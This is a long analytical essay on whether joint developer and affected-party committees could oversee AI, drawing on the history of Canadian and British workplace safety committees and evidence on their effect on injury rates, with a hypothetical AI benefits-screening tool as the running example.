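# Can joint committees of developers and affected parties provide meaningful AI oversight?

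## How joint safety committees work and what an AI version would be

A joint safety committee is a standing body of an employer's managers and workers, usually in equal numbers, that deals with workplace hazards. Some employers set one up voluntarily or agree to one in bargaining with a union. A committee required by law is called a mandated committee. Canada's national centre for occupational health and safety says in *What is a Joint Health & Safety Committee?* that the arrangement is useful because workers know the tasks in detail and managers know the company's policies and procedures.

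Unions, legislators, researchers and some AI companies now propose something similar for artificial intelligence. The people who build or run an AI system would sit on a committee with the people whose work, income, rights or safety its output can affect. Oversight is meaningful here if the committee changes decisions or reduces people's exposure to harm. A committee that meets and keeps minutes but has neither effect is symbolic.

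Safety committees are the best-documented precedent for this idea. Some have been required by law for about fifty years, and workplace injuries can be counted, so researchers can at least try to measure whether the committees help. Bernard's (1995) chapter on Canada's mandated committees, *Canada*, gives an estimate of 50,000 in Ontario alone. It also reports a 1986 survey of more than 3,000 Ontario workplaces, which found a committee in 93 percent of those required to have one. However, only about 22 percent of the workplaces with committees complied fully with the law.

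### Where the committees came from

Saskatchewan, a Canadian province of about a million people, was the first to require joint committees. *The Occupational Health Act, 1972* became law on 5 May of that year and required an "occupational health committee" in every workplace with ten or more people. Each committee had two to twelve members. At least half had to represent employees outside management, who chose them by election or through their union. The committee received complaints, helped identify and control hazards, and recorded the outcome of each complaint. Within a few years, according to Bernard, the province had over 2,500 committees covering 80 percent of its workforce outside farming.

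Canadians usually describe the system that grew from this law in terms of three rights. Workers have a right to know about the hazards around them. They have a right to participate in finding, assessing and reducing those hazards, mainly through the committee. And each worker has a right to refuse work they reasonably believe is dangerous.

Bernard credits the 1972 law with all three rights, but the Act's text does not support this, since none of its 26 sections lets a worker refuse anything. The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's entry *Occupational Health and Safety Legislation* fits the text better, describing a gradual development during the 1970s under Bob Sass, the official who ran the province's program. So the committee came first, and the rest of the system developed around it. Sass came to think that no part of it worked alone. *Profits First, Safety Second* (2022), a critical history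 of the Canadian system, quotes his comparison of the rights to gears: "remove one and the machinery breaks down". If Sass was right, an AI committee that offers people seats but no right to information and no way to refuse would not work.

Britain arrived at a similar idea in the same year. A committee under Lord Robens, a former politician who chaired the National Coal Board, had spent two years reviewing the country's safety law. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022), a retrospective by former staff of the British safety regulator, the committee's philosophy was that whoever creates a risk must manage it, in consultation with the people exposed to it. Robens considered safety part of efficient management but "not a management prerogative", and wanted employers to have a general legal duty to consult their workers. Parliament put that duty into the Health and Safety at Work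 Act of 1974. Detailed regulations followed in 1977 for workplaces with unions, and only in 1996 for workplaces without them.

The finished Robens report cannot have been the model for Saskatchewan's law, although *Profits First, Safety Second* presents the law as following it. The British government made its statement on the report to Parliament on 19 July 1972 (Hansard 1972), more than ten weeks after the Saskatchewan Act became law. Robens had been at work since 1970, so some of the report's thinking may have reached Saskatchewan before it was finished.

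Ontario's version came out of its mines. In 1974, after uranium miners at Elliot Lake walked out over lung disease, the province appointed the engineer James Ham to investigate. Ham (1976), in *Report of the Royal Commission on the Health and Safety of Workers*, concluded that divided jurisdictions had left it unclear who should act on a problem, and that workers had been "denied effective participation" in solving it. Ham broke participation down into three elements:

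- knowledge, meaning ready access to information about working conditions and about the state of the workers' health
- "contributive responsibility", meaning the chance to offer insight from experience
- "direct responsibility", meaning the power to make operative decisions that influence conditions at work

Ontario took the idea of the internal responsibility system from Ham's report. Under this system, employers and workers manage hazards jointly, backed by government inspectors. The province's Occupational Health and Safety Act of 1978 put most of Ham's positions into law, although the Act never mentions the system by name, as the Government of Ontario's *Internal Responsibility System* notes. LOARC's *Internal Responsibility* (2010), a review by a group of Ontario union representatives, health practitioners and academics, says workers gained information and training, representatives and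 committees, and the right to refuse unsafe work. The committees could advise, but they got little of what Ham called direct responsibility. Unions complained from the outset that this gave workers responsibility without influence over management, and some of their safety specialists began calling it the "eternal responsibility system".

### One hazard, from report to reply

The current rules, as the Government of Ontario sets them out in its guide to the committees, show what an advisory committee can do. Imagine a packing plant with 60 workers and a conveyor belt whose guard keeps coming loose. At that size the plant must have a committee of at least four people. The workers, or their union if they have one, choose at least half of them, and the employer chooses the rest from its managers. Each side picks a co-chair. (A plant with 6 to 19 workers would normally have a single safety representative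 instead, a worker whom the other workers choose and who has similar powers to inspect and recommend.)

A worker who notices the guard must report it to a supervisor or the employer. If the response is unsatisfactory, the worker takes the problem to the committee. The committee may also find the problem itself, because one of its worker members inspects the plant at least once a month. The committee must consider the hazard within a reasonable time, and would typically write a recommendation to the employer, such as replacing the guard. The guide encourages consensus, but if the members try in good faith and fail to agree, either co-chair can send a recommendation alone, so neither side can block one by withholding its agreement.

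The employer now has 21 calendar days to answer in writing. A yes must come with a timetable. A no must come with reasons.

The employer can reject a recommendation. The committee cannot overrule that decision, and the recommendation does not automatically go to anyone who can. Workers can complain to the ministry, however, and an inspector who visits can read the committee's minutes and take a worker member along on the inspection. The strongest way to involve an inspector is to refuse work. If a worker refuses to run a conveyor, for example, the supervisor investigates with a worker member of the committee present. If that doesn't settle the matter, someone must call an inspector, who has to investigate. In some circumstances, a trained worker member and a trained employer member can also jointly order work to stop. This was a compromise after a long dispute over whether the worker member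 should be able to do so alone.

So the committee's influence depends on a written record, a deadline and the possibility that an outsider with legal authority will turn up. In a phrase LOARC quotes, Ham saw the inspectorate's job as keeping the company-level system "alert and responsive". LOARC objects that Ontario's inspectors instead waited for workers and committees to raise the alarm, and took a lack of complaints to mean there were no problems.

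A deeper disagreement is over whether employers and workers share an interest in safety, which is an assumption behind the internal responsibility system. *Profits First, Safety Second* argues that employers can see and must bear the cost of a safety measure, while workers get most of the benefit, so employers will act mainly where safety pays. That seems right about the incentive, but it doesn't follow that an advisory committee never overcomes it. Bernard recounts a case at the telephone company Bell Canada, where joint committees ran a series of studies showing that monitoring individual employees' performance caused harmful stress. The worker members persuaded the company to end the practice, which the union had failed to achieve through ordinary bargaining. This is only one case, and Bernard heard it from a union official, Gary Cwitco, though Cwitco was a critic of the system with no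 obvious reason to flatter it. The case is unusually relevant to AI oversight because the hazard was a way of measuring people and the committee won with evidence.

### How a joint committee differs from its neighbours

Of several bodies that do similar-sounding work, the closest is the works council, an elected body of employees, common in Europe, with legal rights to information and consultation and, on some matters, a right of consent. A works council deals with working life in general, while a Canadian safety committee advises on safety, and Bernard calls it "a far cry" from the European model. The difference in power is easy to miss because both bodies consult. Trebilcock explains in *Labour Relations and Human Resources Management* that when a body is purely consultative, the employer has no obligation to follow what the workers' representatives want.

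Unlike a company ethics board, an external audit or a regulator, a joint committee gives the people exposed to a hazard a permanent place alongside the people who manage it. A company usually selects the members of its ethics board, often for their expertise, and decides what they will see. People exposed to the company's products may have no seat, or may keep one only as long as the company likes. An external auditor checks a system against some standard, writes a report and leaves. A regulator stays, and can issue orders and impose penalties, but it is a public authority watching many firms from outside. A joint committee can exist alongside all three, and joint safety committees were never meant to work without a regulator.

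Bernard suggested in 1995 that mandated committees might next cover technological change, and noted that no Canadian jurisdiction had yet required committees for the general workforce on any subject except safety. Some workplaces now have committees that deal with AI, mostly established through collective bargaining.

### Three parties instead of two

A factory committee has two sides because a factory has roughly two groups, the employer who runs the machine and the workers who stand next to it. An AI system can easily have three. The developer is the company that builds or substantially modifies the system. The deployer is the employer, agency or firm that uses it on or with people. An affected party is anyone whose work, rights, income or safety the output can change, whether or not that person interacts with the system.

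Imagine a public benefits agency that uses a screening tool to decide which applications go through. The software company that builds the tool is the developer, and the agency is the deployer. The affected parties are the applicants and the agency's caseworkers, whose jobs now involve handling what the tool produces. Suppose the tool makes 5,000 decisions a day and, in normal operation, gets 2% of them wrong, or 100 a day. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

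A committee of agency managers and caseworkers would look just like a safety committee, but it would not include the company that built the tool. Factories have a mild form of this problem, since other companies make their machines. The manager of a small mine told Ham's commission that mines wanting quieter equipment were "at the mercy of the manufacturers to a large extent". Ham did not expect a committee at the mine to fix this, and proposed that the industry and the manufacturers develop noise standards with the national standards body. A drill maker mostly has no further role after delivery, but an AI developer can often change the tool by remote update while the agency is using it. A monthly inspection works for a loose machine guard because the guard will probably still be loose the next day. A screening tool that a committee examined in March may have changed by April, and the caseworkers'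 screens might not show it.

Harm from such a tool is also often statistical, and the person harmed can't see it. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Caseworkers see more decisions, but may still not see enough to notice a change in the error rate. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 decisions a day, errors fall at random, and, optimistically, the caseworker recognises every error on sight. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in a day is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. If an update doubles the rate to 4%, the chance is still about 20%. Across the whole agency, the same change raises the daily count from about 100 errors to about 200, while chance alone would normally move it by only about 10. Someone with the pooled records, and some way of telling which decisions were wrong, could spot the change within a day.

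Safety committees may offer lessons about hazards like this, because Ontario's system began with one. A miner could not foresee lung cancer from the dust and radiation of a single shift. Ham's remedy was largely to keep exposure and hearing records for individual miners, in a form that researchers could link, and to check the hearing of sample groups statistically every five years. *Profits First, Safety Second* argues that the Canadian system nevertheless went on concentrating on obvious physical dangers and failed to deal with slow or hidden ones such as occupational disease. If so, the precedent is weakest for roughly the kind of hazard that AI oversight most needs it to cover.

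Finally, many of the people an AI system affects are not employees of anyone involved. In Ontario, a committee's worker members must work at the workplace, and either their fellow workers or a union chooses them. The agency's caseworkers could readily fill those seats, but the applicants have no shared workplace, no union and no list of one another's names. They can exercise something like a worker's right to refuse only by going without the benefit.

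## What the injury studies show

A joint committee for an AI system would face harder conditions than a factory's safety committee does, so it helps to know how well factory committees work. The cleanest test would randomly assign committees to half of several hundred factories and count injuries for a few years. Almost nobody had tried anything like this as of 2013, when Morse, Bracker and colleagues described "essentially no intervention research" on the subject in *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees*. Researchers instead compare workplaces with and without committees, or workplaces before and after a law takes effect, and adjust as best they can for other differences.

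### Where the claim of "half the injuries" came from

The most influential figure comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used answers from 432 private manufacturing establishments in a 1990 national survey of British workplaces. The survey asked, for the first time, both how many injuries each workplace had had in the past year and how it managed safety.

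They sorted the factories into eight arrangements. In one of them, management dealt with safety alone. In the other seven, workers had some formal voice, which could be a single representative, a general committee that also covered safety, or a committee devoted to safety. They then estimated the injury rate under each arrangement, adjusting for the size of the factory, the share of women, manual workers and union members, the industry and the region. For factories where management acted alone, the estimate was 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees. Compared with that, factories with a dedicated safety committee had:

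- 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 if unions chose all the worker members
- 3.4 fewer if unions chose some of them
- 4.9 fewer if unions chose none of them

The middle figure was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The last figure is surprising because committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as those with only union-chosen members. Reilly and colleagues used this result to argue that the law should also require committees in workplaces without unions.

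Most official documents reported the study's result differently. *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2004) traces how the claim changed. In 1999 and 2000, British government documents cited the study as showing "over 50% fewer injuries" in workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees than in those with no consultation, which is a fair reading of the 5.7 figure. By 2003, the Health and Safety Commission was writing that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% lower "than average". The study's own numbers contradict that version. The average rate for manufacturing in the 1990 survey was 5.3 per 1,000, and the estimate for factories with fully union-chosen committees was 4.9, only about 8% lower. The rate of 10.6 was for the minority of factories, 67 in all, where management acted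 alone.

A cost-benefit analysis for the 1996 regulations on workplaces without unions also used the study. The analysis attributed a 33% reduction in injuries to having a representative without a committee, then assumed that employers who talked to workers individually would achieve something similar, although Reilly and colleagues had not examined individual consultation. The TUC, Britain's union federation, still opens the evidence section of *The Union Effect* with the 1995 study.

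### What happened when others repeated the analysis

Nichols and colleagues tried to reproduce the result from the same survey, but first they had to rebuild the sample. The 1995 paper did not fully explain how it sorted the factories, so they worked out some of the rules by matching its published averages. They ended up with 436 factories instead of 432, in almost the same proportions across the eight arrangements. A difference this small should hardly have affected the result if the original finding was robust.

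The new estimate of the injury rate under management alone was 5.1 per 1,000, less than half the original figure. The rate was 4.5 in factories where unions chose all the worker members of a safety committee. The difference between the two had shrunk from 5.7 injuries per 1,000 to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between management alone and committees without union-chosen members was not significant either. Only one arrangement still showed a significant benefit, and that result was based on 12 factories.

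The likely reason is that the model had 42 variables, including 19 industries and 11 regions, but only about 430 factories. That is roughly ten factories per variable, and some industries had four or fewer. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful of factories can change the results. For example, the original analysis estimated 27.5 injuries per 1,000 for timber and furniture factories, while the replication estimated 12.

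Nichols and colleagues then simplified the model by merging the 19 industries into three groups and the eight arrangements into two, management alone and any kind of joint arrangement. This model gave 3.4 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 2.9 under joint arrangements, or about 15% fewer. The result just missed the usual threshold for significance. If joint arrangements made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time.

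They then analysed the 1998 edition of the survey, which had usable data for 288 factories. It defined injury more broadly, including more burns, for example, and the average rate in manufacturing was 16 per 1,000. The detailed model gave inconsistent estimates for the various joint arrangements, ranging from 13.7 to 36.7 per 1,000, against 19.8 for management alone, and the lowest estimate depended on a single factory. In the simplified model, joint arrangements were associated with 0.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 on a base of 16.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

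All the models so far rest on the doubtful assumption that committees affect injuries but injuries don't affect committees. If a bad accident leads workers to demand a committee, committees will end up in dangerous factories and may look useless, or even harmful, when they are helping. Statisticians call this problem endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause is partly a result of the outcome, or that a third factor affects both. Unions were an obvious third factor in Britain in 1990, because only workplaces with unions had a legal right to call for a safety committee.

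Nichols and colleagues tested the 1998 data for endogeneity and found it. The standard remedy is an instrument, something that influences whether a factory has a joint arrangement but has no other connection with its injuries. The analyst then uses only the variation in joint arrangements that the model can predict with the instrument's help. Nichols and colleagues added average pay as an instrument. The corrected model gave 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without, a significant difference of more than a quarter.

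This is the replication's most favourable result, but it is hard to rely on. Pay is probably linked to injuries in other ways, since dangerous work may pay extra and a profitable firm can afford both higher wages and better safety guards. Both estimates are also far above the actual average of 16, which is odd. Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that not all their tests produced this result. A further check showed a significant benefit with one statistical method for count data, but not with a closely related method that allows for more scatter.

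Other studies using the 1998 survey did not support the original finding either. According to Nichols and colleagues, Hillage and others (2000) found higher injury rates in workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members than in those where management acted alone. Fenn and Ashby (2001) found that unions and joint arrangements were associated with more reported injuries and illnesses. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone. Even this seems slightly too strong, since it relies on one result that narrowly missed statistical significance and another that used a questionable instrument. The replication does show that the claim about halving injuries has no reliable support.

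### When a law or a discount produces the committee

The British surveys covered factories at a single point in time. Governments deciding whether to require committees need a comparison of injuries before and after a mandate, and Ontario offers one. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) is a study of the effect of the province's safety law, based on compensation records from individual firms. The records cover lost-time accidents, those serious enough to keep a worker off the job. They run from 1976 to 1989, which includes several years before mandated committees spread and several years after.

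Accident rates fell significantly at workplaces where both management and labour had some sympathy for managing safety jointly. Where either side resisted, mandating committees appears to have had little effect. This is the most useful finding in the literature for designing a new kind of committee, because it concerns change over time and identifies a condition for success. A law can't create that sympathy, though it can make a company attend meetings. The main doubt is whether the committees caused the improvement, since employers who welcomed joint management may have been about to improve safety anyway.

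Other Canadian research has produced broadly similar findings. Ostry and Yassi (2004) describe a study of Quebec and Ontario by Tuohy and Simard, which found lower injury rates in workplaces whose committees had equal numbers of union and management members than in workplaces without such committees. They also cite a review by O'Grady, who concluded that having a committee does not necessarily improve injury rates.

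Only some US states require committees. Smitha, Kirk and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, compared 42 states from 1992 to 1997. Using 3,286 observations, each for one manufacturing industry in one state and year, they related the share of the workforce covered by a committee law to the rate of injuries that led to days off or restricted work. Of the four kinds of state safety law they studied, committee laws had the strongest association with fewer injuries. Full coverage was associated with about 7.5% fewer injuries than no coverage, if the coverage measure runs from 0 to 1, as the other percentages in the model appear to.

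One reason for caution is that the same model links more safety inspections to more injuries, presumably because inspectors go where the injuries are. The model cannot fully separate responses to injuries from causes of them. It might therefore understate the benefit of committee laws, because states with bad records were also more likely to pass safety laws. Of the 24 states that introduced new requirements between 1990 and 1997, 16 had injury rates above the national average. However, the published model has no separate baseline for each state, so if states with committee laws had safer factories for some unmeasured reason, the model would wrongly attribute the difference to the laws. Many states also adopted these laws while overhauling workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for work injuries, and the model controls for only some of those reforms.

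Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms with a certified joint committee 5% off their workers' compensation premiums. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) compared participating firms with non-participants. Larger firms and firms with more injuries were more likely to join, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The study therefore used propensity score matching, which estimates each firm's probability of joining from its characteristics and compares joiners with non-joiners that had a similar probability.

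Injury rates at the participating firms fell no faster than at the matched firms. But within an audited group of participants, rates fell more at firms that complied well with the program's rules than at firms that complied poorly. Injury rates also fell at firms that trained their committee members, as the rules required. An earlier version of the study (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the program probably prevents injuries when firms carry it out, but that too few did so for an overall effect to appear. That is plausible and consistent with the Ontario evidence. But firms that follow rules about committees may also follow other safety rules, in which case compliance is a sign of a careful firm and provides little evidence about the effect of committees.

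The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry is still confident in safety committees. Its *Certification Process Overview* calls them "a proven tool" for keeping employees injury-free and reports that more than 13,000 employers have saved over $874 million in premiums.

Newer insurance figures don't look much better for the program. In its *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026), the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau calculated what discount would have brought certified firms' losses, per dollar of premium, into line with other firms'. For 2006 to 2022, certified firms would have needed a 2% surcharge, but they received a 5% discount throughout. The figures show that the discount is too generous for the losses that followed, but they are much weaker evidence on whether committees prevent injuries, because the bureau's measure of premium already takes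 account of each firm's own claims record. If a committee reduced injuries years ago and kept them down, the firm's premium would have fallen too, and the improvement would largely disappear from the comparison.

### Differences between one committee and another

If some committees work and others don't, it would be useful to know why. Committee members are an obvious source, but their accounts are not entirely reliable.

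For *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* (1984), Boden, Hall and colleagues surveyed 290 large manufacturing firms in Massachusetts and got 127 replies. They couldn't obtain enough injury records, so they instead used inspection records from OSHA, the federal safety agency. Among the 74 unionised firms, those with joint committees had neither fewer worker complaints to OSHA nor fewer serious violations per hour of inspection than those without. The paper also reports an earlier study by Cooke and Gautschi of 113 firms in Maine, in which setting up a joint committee was associated with a small but not statistically significant decrease in time lost to injuries.

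Boden and colleagues then interviewed 41 committee members at 13 firms, and 94% of them said their committee had an effect on health and safety. More than a third of those reported only slight improvements, but the 94% figure still contrasts sharply with the inspection data. Firms whose members rated their committee as effective had fewer complaints and somewhat fewer serious violations. But firms whose committees gave members more powers and reviewed more items at meetings had, if anything, a higher number of serious violations. These comparisons included only 11 or 12 workplaces, so almost any pattern could be due to chance. Boden and colleagues suggested that the commitment of both sides matters more than features such as the committee's size or how often it meets. Lewchuk and colleagues found something similar in Ontario twelve years later.

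Morse and colleagues studied a larger group but had no comparison group. Connecticut requires a committee at every employer with 25 or more employees, so all 176 factories in their survey had one. They could only examine which committees were associated with lower injury rates.

Resolving problems quickly may help reduce injuries. Factories averaged 2.8 injuries per 100 workers a year where the committee's chair said that more than 90% of problems were resolved within 30 days, 3.7 where the chair said 76 to 90%, and 4.0 where the chair said 51 to 75%. The trend is plausible but was not statistically significant. Chairs, who were nearly all managers, also reported faster fixes than other members did, so they may have overstated the speed.

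Injury rates were more strongly associated with disagreement between managers and workers. In 49 factories, Morse and colleagues compared how safe the managers and workers on the committee thought the workplace was. The further apart their views were, the higher the injury rate tended to be, regardless of which side was more optimistic. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An AI committee could easily measure this kind of disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because nearly all of it came from nine unionised factories and there was no relationship in the 38 without unions.

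Another result from the same survey shows why nobody should base advice directly on these associations. Committees with a member from the second or third shift had an injury rate of 4.6 per 100, against 2.6 for the rest, one of the most statistically convincing differences in the study. Factories that run at night are probably more dangerous, or factories with many injuries try harder to include everyone, so the result is no reason to take away the night shift's seat. Morse and colleagues also ran dozens of such comparisons without adjusting for the number, so a few would have looked significant by chance. They point to a study of construction firms by Hoonakker and others (2005) in which regular safety meetings were associated with higher injury rates at a single point in time but with lower rates when the researchers followed firms over several years.

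The broadest attempt to put this literature together is the University of British Columbia's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*, which Annalee Yassi's team carried out in 2010 and 2011. It found 31 studies that met its criteria. The team used realist review, which looks for the conditions under which something works and the mechanism that makes it work, and brought in experts from government, employers and unions to help interpret the studies. The mechanisms it identified included adequate information and education. These findings can help with designing committees, but the method does not produce an average effect. The review also started from the widespread belief that a committee is necessary but not sufficient for a safe workplace. It looked for what makes committees effective, which does not test whether they are necessary. Safety research in general has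 a similar weakness. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which reviewed existing reviews of all kinds of safety measures, describes those reviews as limited and uneven in quality.

### Three other explanations

Several factors other than the committees themselves could explain the results above. Some would make committees look better than they are, and others worse.

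**Reporting.** Almost all of these studies count reported injuries, and many injuries go unreported. A good committee may encourage workers to report a strained back that they would otherwise have kept quiet about, so reported injuries may rise even as the factory becomes safer. Rewards for avoiding recorded injuries can have the opposite effect, discouraging reports and making a workplace look safer than it is. One Connecticut workplace gave its employees a slice of pizza for every 14 days without a recorded injury and a pizza party after 112 days.

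One way to test for this is to separate minor injuries from serious ones, which are harder to hide. The yearly tables in the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *2024 Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program Analysis of Experience* (2024) allow a rough version of this test. In 2006, certified firms filed about 30% more claims per dollar of premium than other firms, but their average claim was about 31% smaller. Claims that involved lost wages were equally frequent in both groups. Better reporting of minor injuries would produce roughly this pattern. By 2018, however, certified firms also had about 17% more wage-loss claims per dollar of premium, which better reporting explains less easily. The certified firms were also far larger, and large firms may well report differently whether or not they have a committee. Better reporting could therefore plausibly explain some of the disappointing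 results, but nobody can say how many.

An AI committee would face this problem almost immediately. If the benefits agency from the earlier example set up a committee and showed its caseworkers how to report errors in the screening tool, the number of recorded errors would probably rise. A critic could then cite the rise as proof that the committee had failed. The agency could avoid this by checking a random sample of decisions from before and after the committee was set up, which would measure errors whether or not anyone reported them.

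**Selection.** Workplaces don't acquire committees at random. Pennsylvania firms with more injuries were more likely to join the program. Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, concluded from the 1998 survey that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. Nichols and colleagues criticised the analysis for using an unconventional method on a fraction of the available cases. This kind of selection hides a real benefit. But employers who care about safety may also be quicker to set up a committee and take it seriously, which would make committees appear to reduce injuries even if they don't. Matching, as in Pennsylvania, deals fairly well with the first kind of selection because past injuries are on record, but badly with the second because employers' attitudes are not.

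**Union strength.** A committee in a unionised factory may work because the union supports it, or the union may reduce injuries independently of the committee. In the British replication's simplified models of the 1998 data, a factory where every full-time manual worker belonged to a union would have about 46% fewer injuries than an otherwise similar factory with no members, while having a joint arrangement made a difference of only about 4%. This seems to support the second explanation strongly, but the union effect in the 1990 data was much smaller and not significant. In the American state comparison, injuries were higher where more workers were in unions. In a follow-up article, *Trade Unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) called results on unions and injury rates "often indeterminate", which seems right. We cannot tell from these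 studies whether a committee would do as well without a union behind it.

### How large an effect the evidence permits

The table shows the main estimates on a common scale, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The intervals account for chance but not for the biases just described, so the real uncertainty is wider.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in injuries | Range |
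|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 data | Safety committee with all worker members union-chosen, against management alone | 54% fewer | 20% to 71% fewer |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 data, same model | Same | 12% fewer | 34% fewer to 20% more |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 data, simplified | Any joint arrangement, against management alone | 15% fewer | 29% fewer to 1% more |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, simplified | Same | 4% fewer | 19% fewer to 12% more |
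| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, corrected for endogeneity | Same | 28% fewer | Not given |
| Smitha and colleagues, 42 US states | Full coverage by a committee law, against none | 7.5% fewer | 3% to 12% fewer |
| Liu and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Joining the discount program, against matched firms | No detectable difference | Not given |

Supporters of committees can point out that every estimate in the table shows either no effect or a benefit, and that a small average effect is compatible with a large benefit in the minority of workplaces that follow all the rules. In the 1986 Ontario survey, only about 22% of workplaces with committees complied fully. If committees in those workplaces prevented 30% of injuries, a figure invented for illustration, and the others prevented none, the average reduction would be 0.22 times 30%, or 6.6%, which is close to the American estimate.

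A sceptic can explain the same numbers without crediting the committees. Good employers run good committees and also have fewer injuries, so some committees look effective only because good employers run them. On this view, the small average effect in the state comparison comes from other reforms made at about the same time, and the matched comparison in Pennsylvania, which found no effect, is more reliable.

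The Ontario study counts somewhat against the full sceptical view. The sympathetic employers were presumably sympathetic before the law, yet accident rates at their workplaces fell under the new system. Those employers could have been improving for other reasons, however. Committees probably prevent some injuries where both sides want them to, and requiring them everywhere probably reduces injuries by between zero and about 15% on average. The average reduction could be larger, but showing that would take better evidence than one corrected model with a doubtful instrument.

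The people involved could not tell an effect of this size from luck. At the average rate in the Connecticut survey, 3.1 injuries per 100 workers a year, the packing plant with 60 workers would have just under two injuries a year. A 7.5% reduction would prevent about one injury every seven years. In a state with a million factory workers, the same reduction would prevent more than 2,000 injuries a year.

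Morse and colleagues estimated that the average Connecticut committee took up 1,167 hours of its members' time a year, at a cost of about $40,500. Even at half that cost, the packing plant would spend roughly $140,000 in staff time for each injury its committee prevented. If its committee were one of the hypothetical good ones that prevent 30% of injuries, the figure would be about $36,000. These figures leave out the committees' other useful work, including on illnesses that injury counts miss. But they do mean that the case for requiring committees depends heavily on how many turn out to be good.

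## How members are chosen and protected

A committee's quality depends partly on who sits on it, and Canadian law sets a few rules about membership. In most provinces, according to Bernard, the employer's representatives may not outnumber the workers', but in Ontario workers may hold more than half the seats. The Government of Ontario's *Part II administration*, a guide to Part II of the province's safety law, adds that worker members may have no managerial duties, so an employer can't put a supervisor in a worker's seat.

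The employer chooses its own members, but Ontario requires them to exercise managerial functions and, as far as possible, to work at the same site. The rule is presumably meant to ensure that these members can agree to changes without first asking permission, but it doesn't guarantee this. A shift supervisor at the packing plant exercises managerial functions but may have no authority to buy a new conveyor guard. Similarly, a team leader at a benefits agency might work with the screening tool every day but be unable to suspend it.

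Equal seats also don't produce equal influence. The researchers behind the 1986 Ontario survey concluded that managers had more influence, even though 67% of managers and 60% of workers on committees generally agreed that the two sides had equal influence. Managers had wide discretion over which decisions came before the committee, had closer links to the government's inspectors and were mostly better trained. Quebec gives each side one vote however many members it has, which stops either side from gaining votes by adding members but doesn't address these advantages.

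### When workers do not really choose

Where there is a union, it normally decides how to pick the worker members. Elsewhere the workers choose, but most Canadian laws don't say how, and the employer is responsible for setting up the committee. As a result, a manager can end up choosing the workers' representative. Suppose the manager of a packing plant without a union asks for volunteers, gets none, and then persuades a reliable packer to take the seat. Nobody objects, and the committee has the right number of workers. But the packer owes the seat to the manager, and the other workers may not know they have a representative.

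*Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* (Ferdosi, 2026) cites earlier research on Ontario which found that some committees exist only on paper, that workers may not know who represents them, and that employers can dominate the proceedings. One inexpensive remedy is to publish the members' names. CUPE 5167's *5167 Joint Health & Safety Committee Worker Rep Guide* (2025), written for representatives in one local of Canada's largest public-sector union, puts the list of members first among the documents that every workplace should post on its safety board. A benefits agency could print a contact for its committee on every decision letter. It could also ask a random sample of caseworkers to name their representative; if hardly any can, the committee is probably symbolic.

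### Backing from outside

Besides running elections, a union can train the people it puts forward and take up a problem when management ignores the committee. The British injury figures could not separate the effect of a union from that of a committee. Two more recent studies from Ontario don't fully separate them either, but they give some idea of how a union might help.

Ferdosi used an online survey from late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 440 respondents who had worked that year and said whether a union covered them, 162 were covered. Covered workers more often described clear infection rules and a straightforward way to complain about violations. Many mentioned committees or representatives who inspected the workplace and followed up on problems. A hospital cleaner recalled constant arguments over who had cleaned what, until the joint committee reduced the protocol to a one-page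 checklist on every door. A warehouse worker without a union said masks were compulsory on the day shift and "basically optional at night", because the supervisors disagreed and there was nobody to appeal to.

These accounts are believable but weak evidence that unions caused the difference. The survey recruited people through social media and through labour and community networks, so it may have attracted workers who were already active in safety matters. It had no direct question about whether a workplace had a committee, so the information about committees comes from written comments. Unions covered 61% of public-sector respondents but only 13% of those in private for-profit firms, and public employers also allowed more work from home. Ferdosi ran no statistical tests and makes no causal claim. Stress and anxiety were high in both groups and differed little between them.

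For the much larger construction study, the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, matched the injury claims of more than 58,000 Ontario construction companies from 2012 to 2018 to records of which ones were unionised. According to the Workers Health & Safety Centre's *Safety effect for unionized Ontario construction sites grows stronger*, unionised companies had 31% fewer lost-time claims, compared with 23% fewer in a 2015 version of the study. Their claims for critical injuries, which are hard to hide, were 29% lower, so unionised companies are unlikely to have simply reported less.

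The results by company size give a rough check on whether committees explain the gap. The difference in lost-time claims was 25% for companies with 5 to 19 employees, 24% for those with 20 to 49, and 44% for those with 50 or more. Ontario generally requires a committee at 20 or more workers, so if committees were the main reason, the gap should probably widen at 20, and it doesn't. It does widen at 50, the size at which longer construction projects must also have specially trained committee members and a separate committee of workers from the various trades. This is suggestive at best, because a large company can work on many small sites. The researchers also mention that unionised companies may have more experienced crews and less turnover. The study was done for the Ontario Construction Secretariat, which represents the unionised part of the industry. Unionised construction in Ontario does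 seem to be safer, but the study doesn't show how much of the difference is due to backing for committee members.

### Why a right needs protection

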